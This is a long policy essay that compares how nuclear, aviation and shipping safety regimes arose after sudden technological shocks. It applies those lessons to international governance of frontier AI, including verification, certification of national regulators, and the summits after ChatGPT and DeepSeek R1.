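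Zaidi and Dafoe still see a lesson for AI in how far the idea got. A spectacular new technology can turn a proposal that would normally seem naive into official policy, at least for a while. But they warn that some of its supporters will be cynical or only weakly committed, that officials can use secrecy to win arguments, and that scientists need political allies to keep influence over a plan they have drafted. They also caution that this is one case, and that historians know much more about the American side than the Soviet one.

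The episode is strong evidence against the idea that an alarming enough demonstration will bring agreement, but much weaker evidence against the claim that a demonstration makes agreement easier. Before Hiroshima, no great power would have publicly offered to let an international body own its uranium and run its most important weapons plants. The bomb may have raised the chance of an agreement from almost zero to very low, while also starting the Soviet crash programme.

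Reaching an agreement before the bomb had been demonstrated was no easier. In 1944, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb project and start discussing international control before the weapon was ready. Roosevelt came to suspect that Bohr was a security risk, and Churchill was openly hostile. Few people knew about the project, so the public could not press for talks, and the two leaders did not want to weaken a lead they were about to gain.

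### Five later shocks

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The test, Castle Bravo, was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had expected. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator died that September. The test was both an accident and a demonstration of power, and it gave countries outside the arms race a reason to object. Within about a month, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. Formal talks on a test ban between the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did not begin until October 1958.

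Sputnik is the clearest example of a sudden advance that sped up a race. The Soviet Union launched it, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a bomb to America. Within a year, the United States had created the space agency NASA, set up a military agency for advanced research and passed a law to fund science education. It also expanded its missile programmes.

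But Sputnik also led President Eisenhower to bring more scientists into the White House, and they advised that other countries could detect most violations of a test ban. That advice helped to start the 1958 talks, so the advance unexpectedly contributed to arms control.

In October 1962, the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two governments came close to war. Some of their messages to each other took hours to arrive. The following June, they agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow. In August 1963, they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

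Good evidence suggests that the Cuban missile crisis contributed to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, because Kennedy and Khrushchev both raised a test ban in the letters that ended the crisis. The Soviet government had turned down an atmospheric ban in 1961 and 1962. The treaty is therefore the closest example in the nuclear record of a government accepting, after a shock, a limit on itself that it had previously refused.

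Other things had also changed by then. Both countries had just completed large series of atmospheric tests, and the treaty let them continue testing underground. They conducted more tests after the treaty than before it. The Soviet Union was also quarrelling with China, which made better relations with the United States more attractive. Western governments had proposed a draft of the partial ban two months before the crisis. The partial ban needed no inspectors because countries could detect atmospheric explosions from outside one another's territory. A ban that included underground tests failed because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year. The crisis was also a near-war over weapons that both sides already had, so it is a poor guide to what a new capability would do.

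China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. Ireland had been campaigning at the UN since 1958 for an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and the General Assembly had unanimously endorsed the idea in 1961. The Chinese test made such an agreement seem urgent. After it, President Johnson appointed a committee, which recommended a much greater effort to stop more countries from following. The United States and the Soviet Union each put forward a draft treaty in 1965. They then argued over American plans to share control of nuclear weapons with allies, including West Germany, before opening the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) for signature on 1 July 1968. China denounced the treaty and did not join until 1992.

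India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year to agree on conditions for selling nuclear technology. More exporters joined them, and they published common guidelines in 1978. These exporters became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines are not legally binding. Earlier work helped here too, because a committee of exporters had been drawing up a list of sensitive equipment since 1971.

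| Event | What followed | Time taken | Evidence that the event mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Baruch Plan, which failed; Soviet crash programme | 10 months; same month | Strong for both |
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | Formal test-ban talks | 4 years 8 months | Strong for the protests, weaker for the talks |
| Sputnik, 1957 | Funding race | Under a year | Strong |
| Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962 | Hotline; Partial Test Ban Treaty | 8 months; 9 months | Strong for the hotline, moderate for the treaty |
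| Chinese test, 1964 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 years 8 months | Moderate; the campaign was already under way |
| Indian test, 1974 | Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines | Under 4 years | Strong; the rules addressed the kind of export India had used |

Long gaps make these links less convincing, because the Cold War had so many tests and crises that almost any treaty followed one of them within a few years. The table also leaves out demonstrations that led to no agreement. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the United States responded by developing the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, and the first British and French tests led to no comparable treaty.

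The most successful agreements mostly restrained countries other than those that led the negotiations. The NPT let the United States and the Soviet Union keep their weapons, and the suppliers' guidelines restricted what importers could buy. If AI follows this pattern, the leading countries would find it easier to agree on keeping advanced models from others than on limiting their own.

### How the non-proliferation bargain works

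The NPT divides its members into two groups. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons but must not help others acquire them. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections of their civilian nuclear work. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline.

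Almost every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, although India, Pakistan and Israel never did. Many members had no weapons programme to give up, and mainly wanted assurance that their neighbours would not start one. They were in something like an assurance game, and inspections gave them evidence that the others were complying.

The IAEA carries out the inspections under a system called safeguards. A government begins by declaring all its nuclear material and the plants that handle it. Each plant then keeps accounts, much as a bank does, and at regular intervals its operator measures what is actually there. The key figure is the material unaccounted for:

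(opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, it should have 110 kg left. If the operator finds only 108 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. Inspectors check the records, take their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to make sure nobody has moved material between visits. They then judge whether the gap is larger than measurement error could explain.

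The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a first bomb. It aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month, because a country that had prepared in advance could turn it into a weapon in weeks. That month is a practical example of the detection delay in Fearon's model. Inspectors also have to rely on cameras and frequent visits, because accounting isn't precise enough on its own. At a plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error would be 80 kg, enough for ten bombs.

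If inspectors cannot resolve a discrepancy, they report it to the agency's Board of Governors. The board can declare that a country has broken its safeguards agreement and refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Any permanent member can veto sanctions, so the veto, which Baruch wanted to remove, still protects some violators.

In 1992, IAEA analysts found that samples from North Korea did not match what the country had declared. The government refused further access, and the agency's board referred the case to the Security Council the next year. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had found the discrepancy, but the other treaty members could not agree on an effective response.

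Iraq exposed a different weakness. It had joined the NPT and regularly let inspectors into its declared nuclear sites. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers from the Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, a site the IAEA already visited, in buildings Iraq had not declared. The accounts for the declared material had shown no sign of the programme, because a government can account accurately for the material it declares and still hide other material.

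IAEA members responded by reaffirming that the agency could ask to inspect undeclared sites. In 1997, they approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement under which governments declare much more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit many more places, often with a day's notice, and take swabs that reveal tiny traces of nuclear material. More than 140 countries have brought such a protocol into force, but doing so remains voluntary. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also resumed meeting in 1991 after more than a decade, and soon tightened its rules.

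So the discovery of cheating improved verification more than any demonstration of a new weapon had. It revealed a specific fault, and an existing agency had the staff and authority to propose a fix, though the fix still took six years. An early AI agreement with weak checks could improve in a similar way if its members survived the first serious violation.

### How far the nuclear analogy goes

Safeguards work because plutonium and highly enriched uranium are scarce, hard to make and measurable by weight. An AI model has none of these properties once a developer has trained it. The accounts should eventually show a loss if a thief removes 8 kg of plutonium, but an inspector would find nothing missing after a thief copied a model's weights, because the owner would still have them all.

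Advanced chips are the closest physical equivalent to fissile material, and proposals to track them borrow heavily from nuclear controls. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses the nuclear regime as one model for a worldwide cap on the computing power used for AI training. It proposes that experts revise the cap regularly, since such caps soon go out of date. The IAEA has a much easier task because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes far more slowly. Limits on chips would also do nothing about copies of an already trained model.

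AI also has a wider range of civilian uses than nuclear technology. Reactors generate electricity and make medical isotopes, but an inspector in a nuclear plant learns little about the rest of a country's economy or armed forces. A large data centre might train a frontier model while also serving banks, hospitals and the military, so a government would have more to hide from an inspector there. It would also give up far more by renouncing advanced AI than most NPT members gave up by renouncing a bomb they were not building.

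Zaidi and Dafoe add that private companies lead AI development, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from the start, and that additional bombs add little military value once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack. They see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having. On the other hand, in 2021 they expected today's great powers to have less sharply opposed interests than the United States and the Soviet Union had, though it is harder to be confident of that now.

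Researchers disagree about how useful the comparison is. The works Hatz reviewed often use the IAEA as a model for an AI agency, but most also stress its limits. Many writers now prefer combining functions from several institutions to copying one. Baker, whose study is among those reviewed, is more hopeful about verification and argues that it could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if governments focused on chips and developed the methods early.

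Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the Baruch Plan with the NPT. They argue that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, whereas the NPT became possible once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further. They think a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance in AI would look like. If they are right, an AI advance that gave one country a clear lead would delay an agreement, and a rival catching up could bring one closer. In the models of racing, however, a close contest makes competitors less careful.

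Hatz also values the analogy because it gives radical proposals a precedent. This favourable view calls for some caution, because Hatz selected works that explicitly drew lessons from nuclear history, and people who think the comparison is worthless rarely write such works. The review also collects arguments and proposals, so it cannot show which would succeed. Hatz found that early studies often concentrated on the 1940s and the attempt to control a technology before it spread, while more recent ones frequently turn to the NPT, the IAEA and later arms control treaties, which governments negotiated when several countries already had the bomb.

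## Aviation and shipping: how shared safety standards are written and enforced

In civil aviation and shipping, governments apply common safety rules to their own airlines, manufacturers and shipowners. This is closer to what a shared AI standard would require than most nuclear agreements are, since those mainly restrained other countries. Neither industry has a world regulator. Each government enforces the rules at home and can turn away aircraft or ships from countries that fail to enforce them.

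### How governments write aviation standards

In November 1944, 52 governments met in Chicago at the invitation of the United States. On 7 December they signed the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), usually called the Chicago Convention, which took effect in April 1947. The war had produced long-range aircraft and many new airfields, and governments expected airlines to use both as soon as it ended. That prospect, rather than a crash, prompted the conference. An airliner might cross half a dozen countries in a day, and it would be in danger if each country had its own signals and radio procedures.

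The Chicago Convention is a rare safety agreement that followed a leap in capability rather than an accident. However, the leap gave countries little reason to compete by lowering safety standards. An airline could not use a foreign route unless the country at the other end let it land, so every government gained if the others adopted the same rules. In Fearon's terms, the main problem was choosing a common arrangement, and cheating was a smaller concern. Governments could also work from an earlier convention, signed in Paris in 1919.

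The delegates left out issues they could not agree on. The United States wanted airlines to compete on international routes with few restrictions and Britain wanted more control, so Article 6 only requires an airline to get each country's permission for scheduled flights. Article 3 excludes military, customs and police aircraft. The Soviet Union did not attend and joined only in 1970. An AI agreement could likewise begin with civilian developers and without every major power, although civilian and military AI are harder to separate than civilian and military aircraft.

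The Chicago Convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency with 193 members. Article 37 requires it to adopt standards on subjects such as airworthiness, pilot licences, air traffic control and accident investigation. Technical experts draft a standard, and ICAO's Council, a body of 36 governments, adopts it by a two-thirds vote. The standard then takes effect unless a majority of all members object. Parliaments do not have to ratify each standard, but the process still usually takes about two years.

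A government can depart from a standard, but Article 38 requires it to tell ICAO immediately how its own rules differ, and ICAO must then tell every other member. When a standard is amended, a government that does not change its rules to match has 60 days to notify ICAO. An AI agreement could use the same requirement to expose gaps between national laws. The United States, for example, would have to disclose that its states' rules on stolen model weights apply only when the theft causes injury.

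But governments do not always know where their rules differ. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, only a little over 60% of audited countries had an effective system for finding and reporting differences.

### Who certifies an aircraft, and who accepts the certificate

An airliner needs two approvals. The manufacturer's home country, known as the state of design, issues a type certificate for the design after examining the company's calculations and the results of ground and flight tests. The country where the airline registers the aircraft then issues a certificate of airworthiness for that individual aircraft.

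Article 33 of the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* requires members to recognise one another's certificates of airworthiness and pilot licences if the requirements for issuing them meet ICAO's minimum standards. An aircraft registered in Kenya can therefore land in Paris without French engineers testing it first. If a country's requirements fall below the minimum, other members no longer have to accept its certificates.

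Article 33 does not oblige a country to accept a foreign type certificate when one of its own airlines buys the aircraft. Governments mostly handle such cases through bilateral agreements. The importing country's regulator reviews the foreign certificate, concentrating on new features and on points where its own rules differ, instead of repeating the whole investigation. This saves a great deal of work, but the regulator has to trust the state of design on everything it doesn't check.

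Aviation rules also give manufacturers time to adapt. Under Article 41, a new airworthiness standard does not apply to an aircraft type if the manufacturer submits its prototype for certification within three years of the standard's adoption. Three years is reasonable for an aircraft that takes most of a decade to develop, but an AI company could release several generations of models in that time.

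### Audits and the threat of losing a market

Since 1999, ICAO has audited governments to check whether they have the laws, inspectors and procedures to supervise their own aviation industries. It cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft itself. In the 2022–2024 round, auditors worked from a list of 790 questions. A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions that it answers satisfactorily.

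The average score for 159 countries rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024. ICAO compared repeat audits over those ten years and found that scores had risen in 50 cases, by an average of 21 points, and fallen in 39, by an average of 15. Accident investigation had the lowest average score, at 56%. About 45% of countries were failing to ensure that their aviation or investigation authorities could recruit and keep enough qualified staff, partly because industry paid better. AI regulators would also have to compete for staff with some of the best-paying companies in the world.

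The most serious finding is a "significant safety concern". ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* explains that this means the government's oversight is inadequate, not necessarily that any particular airline is unsafe. Nine such concerns were unresolved at the end of 2024, according to ICAO.

Other governments penalise countries that fall short of ICAO's standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses whether foreign countries supervise their airlines to those standards. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that the FAA can ban a failing country's airlines from operating in the United States. In practice, airlines that already fly there can usually keep their existing services but not add new ones. The FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021, and Mexican airlines could not open new routes to the United States until September 2023,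 when Mexico regained the top rating after amending its aviation laws.

China and the EU have related policies, so a country whose airlines want to reach the largest markets must meet at least some of ICAO's standards. The United States could pressure Mexico without organising a coalition or asking the UN Security Council for sanctions. But a small country that judged the FAA inadequate could hardly pressure the United States in the same way.

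### What the accident figures show

Airlines carried about 5 billion passengers on 38 million flights in 2025. ICAO counted 85 accidents, or 2.2 per million departures. Four were fatal and killed 387 people, 260 of them in a single crash. Trager and colleagues cite a separate count in which accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while the number of passengers grew many thousandfold.

The effect of ICAO's standards on this improvement is hard to measure, because engines, navigation, weather forecasting and pilot training all improved over the same decades. ICAO compares the actual number of fatal accidents with a projection based on the lowest accident rate between 1975 and 1999. Accidents fell well below the projection after the audits began, but ICAO attributes this to the audits together with other factors, including better technology.

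Comparing countries runs into a similar problem, because rich countries can afford both good inspectors and new aircraft. This could help explain the correlation between audit results and accident rates found in an older ICAO report, which the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* quotes. *Flying safe* (Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker, 2025) studied airlines from 70 countries between 1990 and 2016 and accounted for the airlines' finances. It found that airlines had better safety records in countries with stricter regulation, stronger law enforcement and better air transport infrastructure. This supports regulation in general, but the study did not test ICAO's standards.

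No study seems to isolate the standards' effect on safety. A researcher could compare airlines' safety records before and after the FAA downgrades their country's rating with the records of airlines in similar countries, but fatal accidents are now so rare that the result would probably be inconclusive. The case for copying aviation therefore rests more on the plausibility of its methods than on a measured effect.

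### The Boeing 737 MAX and trust in American certificates

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, and regulators elsewhere accepted the design after more limited reviews. The aircraft had a new automatic system, MCAS, that could push its nose down based on a single sensor. On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019 after another faulty reading activated MCAS. The two crashes killed 346 people.

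China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU acted on 12 March. The FAA said the same day that it saw no basis for a grounding, then ordered one on 13 March, shortly after Canada closed its airspace to the aircraft.

An international panel of regulators later found that the FAA had not fully understood MCAS. Boeing had made the system more powerful during development without adequately explaining the change, and Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. Every regulator that relied on the FAA, as the authority for the state of design, was therefore also relying on Boeing.

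Trust in American certification fell, but the bilateral agreements survived. The FAA cleared a modified 737 MAX in November 2020. The European regulator carried out its own review and test flights before clearing the aircraft in January 2021, and said it would examine American designs more closely in future. China approved the changes in December 2021, but its airlines did not resume passenger flights with the aircraft until January 2023. The US Congress passed a law tightening the FAA's supervision of the work it delegates to manufacturers.

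The episode is fairly good evidence that countries can recognise one another's certificates without giving up the power to act on their own. The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* allows a government to close its airspace immediately for public safety, as long as it treats the aircraft of all other countries alike. An AI agreement could similarly let a country suspend a foreign model without leaving the agreement. China's quick response is weaker evidence of a purely technical judgement, because China was in a trade dispute with the United States and was developing a competing aircraft.

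The case is less reassuring about prevention, because foreign regulators also missed the problem before the crashes. AI safety institutes that accepted one another's tests would need enough access to a foreign model to check the most important results themselves, and the developer's government might refuse that access on security grounds. Mistakes would also be harder to correct than in aviation, where regulators can ground an aircraft, because they cannot recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

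### The Titanic and the inspection of ships

The British liner Titanic hit an iceberg on 14 April 1912 and sank early the next morning, killing about 1,500 people. It had lifeboat places for only about half of those on board. It still carried more boats than British law required, because the rules set the number by tonnage and regulators had not updated them for the much larger ships companies were building. The radio operator on a nearby ship, the Californian, had gone to bed and did not hear the distress calls.

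Delegates from 13 countries met in London in November 1913, and on 20 January 1914 they signed the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea. It required:

- lifeboat places for everyone on board
- radio equipment on ships carrying 50 or more people, with round-the-clock listening on many of them
- stronger rules on watertight compartments
- an international patrol to look for ice in the North Atlantic

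The treaty, signed 21 months after the sinking, was due to take effect in July 1915, but by then much of Europe was at war, and it never did. Some countries adopted parts of it in their own laws. Governments signed a replacement in 1929 that took effect in 1933, about 21 years after the sinking. The war stopped the first treaty even though the signatories had not fallen out over lifeboats. A crisis over Taiwan could similarly stop an AI treaty on which Washington and Beijing had no remaining disagreement.

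Unlike Chernobyl, ozone and the other cases in the comparison, the Titanic led to an agreement without the involvement of an existing international organisation. Shipping had no equivalent of the IAEA in 1912, and Britain called the conference itself. The remedies were cheap and obvious enough for governments to agree on them quickly. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that now looks after the convention, did not begin work until 1959.

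The rules proved harder to update than to write. Under the 1960 version of the convention, two-thirds of the members had to accept an amendment, and none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 took effect. Under the 1974 version, which is still in use, most technical amendments take effect on a set date unless more than a third of members object, or members that together hold more than half of the world's merchant tonnage do.

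The country where a ship is registered, called its flag state, is responsible for inspecting and certifying it. Owners can choose a country with which they have no other connection, and Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands have some of the largest registries. Because flag states earn fees from registration, they may be tempted to be lenient with the owners who pay them. An AI company could similarly seek a lenient regulator by training its models abroad.

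Port inspections limit the harm from flag states that enforce the rules poorly. In 1978, the Amoco Cadiz, a tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off the coast of France and spilled its oil. Fourteen European maritime authorities agreed in 1982 to coordinate inspections of foreign ships, and other regions later set up similar systems. Inspectors check a ship's certificates and general condition, look more closely if they find grounds for concern, and can detain the ship until the owner fixes serious faults. They inspect ships more often if the flag state has a poor record. Countries also apply the main rules to ships from non-member states, so an owner cannot avoid them by registering a ship in a country outside the treaty.

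The IMO audits governments but, like ICAO, cannot punish them. Trager and colleagues note that its findings still matter because other countries may detain ships from a country that falls short, or refuse them entry. Even ships from compliant countries can face costly inspections after calling at a non-compliant country's ports.

### Certifying countries' oversight of AI

Trager and colleagues want governments to regulate civilian AI in much the same way. They propose an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify countries' laws and regulators rather than individual companies or models. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell them advanced chips.

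Another model for the proposal is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publicly lists countries with weak controls. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Trager and colleagues caution that money laundering is hard to measure, so better compliance may not mean less laundering. AI regulators could be similarly unsure whether their rules were preventing harm.

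Under the proposal, national regulators would inspect their own companies, so foreign officials would not need to see a developer's algorithms. A country without the necessary experts could ask the new organisation to monitor its companies. Military AI would be outside the system. Trager, Kreps and Harack's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* explains that a few major countries could start the system, and others would then join to keep access to the founders' markets.

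The organisation could also make the trade restrictions a condition of certification. Governments often hesitate to punish a treaty violator because each would prefer that others bear the burden. Under this condition, each certified country would already have the restrictions in its own law, so its government would have to act to avoid enforcing them. But the system could break down if a country with a very large market left.

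Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues to support the link to trade. The study found that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects. The exceptions were treaties about trade and finance, which differ from safety treaties backed by trade penalties. But the study gives the proposal some support, because it identified enforcement as the only design choice with the potential to make other treaties more effective.

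Countries might also challenge the import ban at the World Trade Organization. Trade law allows restrictions that protect life or national security, but a panel may ask whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think a ban based on an agreed international standard would probably pass. A ban on chatbots from an uncertified country seems easier to defend than a ban on furniture from a factory that used such a chatbot to plan deliveries.

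### One model's path through the system

Suppose a Canadian company wants to train a frontier model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and Canada is a certified country. Under the licensing scheme that Trager and colleagues outline, the company would need a licence, as would any model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations and any data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Before training, the company would tell the Canadian regulator what data, methods and hardware it planned to use.

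The regulator would then check that the company had trained the model it described. With 20,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the training would take about 72 days. Data centre records showing 150 days of continuous work would suggest a larger model or a second, undeclared one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that existing compute rules relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. Cloud companies' billing records could support such a check now, but they don't cover chips that developers own and run themselves.

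The company or an outside examiner would next test the model for dangerous capabilities. The regulator could restrict who may use the model, forbid some kinds of further training, and require protection against theft. The international organisation would examine whether Canada had suitable laws, enough experts and a record of enforcing its decisions, but would not test the model itself. A certificate for Canada would therefore not show that a particular model is safe, just as a good ICAO audit does not show that a particular aircraft is safe.

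If a German company then built medical software on the model, it could sell the software in Japan, because all three countries were certified. But if auditors found that the Canadian regulator had been approving models without reading the test results, Canada could lose its certificate. Germany and Japan would then have to stop imports that depended on Canadian AI, and Canada might also lose access to new chips. The Canadian government would have a strong reason to fix its oversight, as Mexico's did.

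The system would work much less well if a thief copied a model's weights to an uncertified country. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so the thief might need only a few dozen, well below the licensing threshold for data centres. A foreign company could use the stolen model to design a drug or write software, and customs officers would see nothing unusual in the product. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and think export controls would have to adapt. The import ban would work best against companies that openly sell AI services, which probably have the most to lose from it.

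### How well aviation and shipping fit AI

By 1944, engineers had decades of experience with aircraft, and investigators could often establish why one had crashed. In its early standards, ICAO mostly wrote down what competent people already did. Tests of AI models are still immature, so an AI standard written today could make a poor test compulsory in dozens of countries. It would be safer for auditors to begin by checking whether a country has a competent regulator with the power to demand information and stop a model's release.

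Airlines also wanted common rules, because passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous and a crash can damage the whole industry. Trager and colleagues observe that the interests of the permanent members of the UN Security Council are largely compatible in aviation but less so in AI. A government may see a rival's advanced model as a military threat, and may try to use an inspection body to learn how the model works. Safer airliners never gave one great power a comparable advantage over another.

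When an aircraft or ship arrives in a country, officials there can inspect it before it leaves. People can use an AI model from another continent, which leaves inspectors nothing to stop at the border. A government could forbid its own companies to buy an uncertified service, but controlling individuals who downloaded a free model would be much harder.

Denying market access also works least well against the countries that matter most. The United States and China have the strongest AI industries and very large markets at home. American export controls already deny China many advanced chips, so there is less left to withhold. Countries that depend on foreign chips and customers would feel the pressure sooner, but they are less likely to train the most dangerous models.

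The adhere-or-race game shows roughly how large a trade penalty would have to be to deter racing. When a capability jump had doubled the prize and the perceived danger was 5%, a state gained 3 by racing against a rival that adhered. Losing market access worth more than 3 would outweigh that gain. If the rival was already racing, the loss would have to exceed 7, and third countries would probably have to impose it.

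A sudden advance in AI could strengthen the threat of exclusion if the country with the new model were among the certified ones, since others would badly want access to that model. It would also give an excluded rival more reason to build its own. If the leading country refused to join, the certified countries could punish it only by giving up the best available model.

The grounding of the 737 MAX suggests a more modest use for the idea. Countries that bought the American aircraft grounded it without a new treaty, and the FAA followed within days. The EU, Japan, India and other large customers could likewise agree on the tests they want before allowing the sale of a frontier model, even without an agreement between Washington and Beijing. But an airline can replace a grounded aircraft with another of similar quality, whereas a ban on a model far better than any alternative would be much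 harder for customers to sustain.

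## What governments agreed after ChatGPT, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Mythos

AI has already advanced suddenly several times, so predictions about how governments would react can be compared with what they did. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, the United States and China signed a declaration about catastrophic risk. Three weeks after the release of DeepSeek R1, the United States refused to sign a much milder text. In the months after Claude Mythos, the two countries agreed to talk and to warn each other of AI incidents, while President Trump continued to reject global rules.

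### ChatGPT and the Bletchley Declaration

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The language model behind it was only slightly better than models that programmers could already use. The main novelty was a free chat window that anyone could use, and analysts estimated that 100 million people were using it within about two months. ChatGPT therefore surprised the public and politicians more than it surprised specialists. GPT-4, a large technical advance, followed in March 2023.

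Researchers and company leaders warned in spring 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, and in June the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a summit on AI safety. It was held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, 11 months after ChatGPT appeared, and 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration there. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to study the risks together and meet again. They did not agree on any tests, thresholds or deadlines, and none of them had to change their laws.

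This is the best evidence in the three cases that a sudden advance can lead rivals to see a shared danger, the third step in the optimistic argument. But governments give up very little by agreeing that a danger exists.

Two weeks after Bletchley, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office, but in November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

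After ChatGPT, only the European Union adopted binding international rules for frontier models. The European Commission's original draft of the AI Act, proposed in April 2021, contained no duties specifically for general-purpose models. Member states began discussing such models a few months before ChatGPT's release, and after it the European Parliament pressed for much fuller rules. France, Germany and Italy argued late in the talks that developers should regulate themselves, but negotiators agreed on a version of the fuller rules in December 2023.

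The EU's response resembles the one after Chernobyl, because an institution already had a draft that negotiators could extend. It also partly passes the test proposed at the start, since 27 governments accepted limits on developers that were not in the original draft. But most companies that train frontier models are American or Chinese, so the Europeans, like the nuclear suppliers, were mainly restraining other countries' industries.

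### What became of the institutes and the company commitments

Around the time of the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body that would test models and develop better tests. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten governments and the EU agreed to link such institutes in a network.

Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Each promised to publish a framework identifying the risks it considered intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below certain thresholds, but the companies chose their own thresholds and nobody could enforce the promise. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit of February 2025, and some companies published theirs late.

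The Seoul commitments have remained influential for longer than one would expect of a voluntary text. California's law and the EU's Code of Practice now both rely on the kind of safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul. Legislators who wanted to regulate frontier models could start from what companies had already agreed to do. This part of the response took more than a year to gain legal force, and by then the summits had moved on to other subjects.

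The institutes survived too, as Downs's theory would predict, but with new names and somewhat different work. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and focused it on crime and national security. In June, the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network dropped "safety" from its name at the end of that year and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

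In September 2025, the American centre reported that, in its tests, DeepSeek's models performed worse than American models and were much easier to hijack with malicious instructions. These findings are useful to anyone choosing a model, but they also show how a government can use a testing institute to promote its own industry, which would make other countries less willing to let that institute examine their models.

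### DeepSeek R1 and the Paris summit

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then the best-known "reasoning" model, on several mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek charged far less for it and let anyone download the weights. R1 was a capability jump only in the sense that few people had expected a Chinese company to get so close to OpenAI so soon, because it did not extend what AI could do.

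Investors reacted first. On 27 January, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss by any company in American history. Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry. Opinion polls showed no comparable alarm among the public.

The Paris summit opened on 10 February, three weeks after R1's release. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which contained much less about catastrophic risk than the Bletchley Declaration. The United States and Britain did not sign. At the summit, Vice President JD Vance warned against paralysing the technology with regulation (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). The British government objected instead that the statement was too vague about global governance and did too little on national security, so its refusal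 is poor evidence that Britain had lost interest in safety.

The Paris summit is weak evidence that a rival's advance speeds up the AI race. France had agreed to host it more than a year before R1. Trump took office on the day DeepSeek released the model, and within hours he revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers to report safety tests of the largest models to the government. The next day he presented Stargate, a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres. Both events came before investors panicked over R1. An administration with these priorities would probably have refused the Paris statement even if DeepSeek had released nothing.

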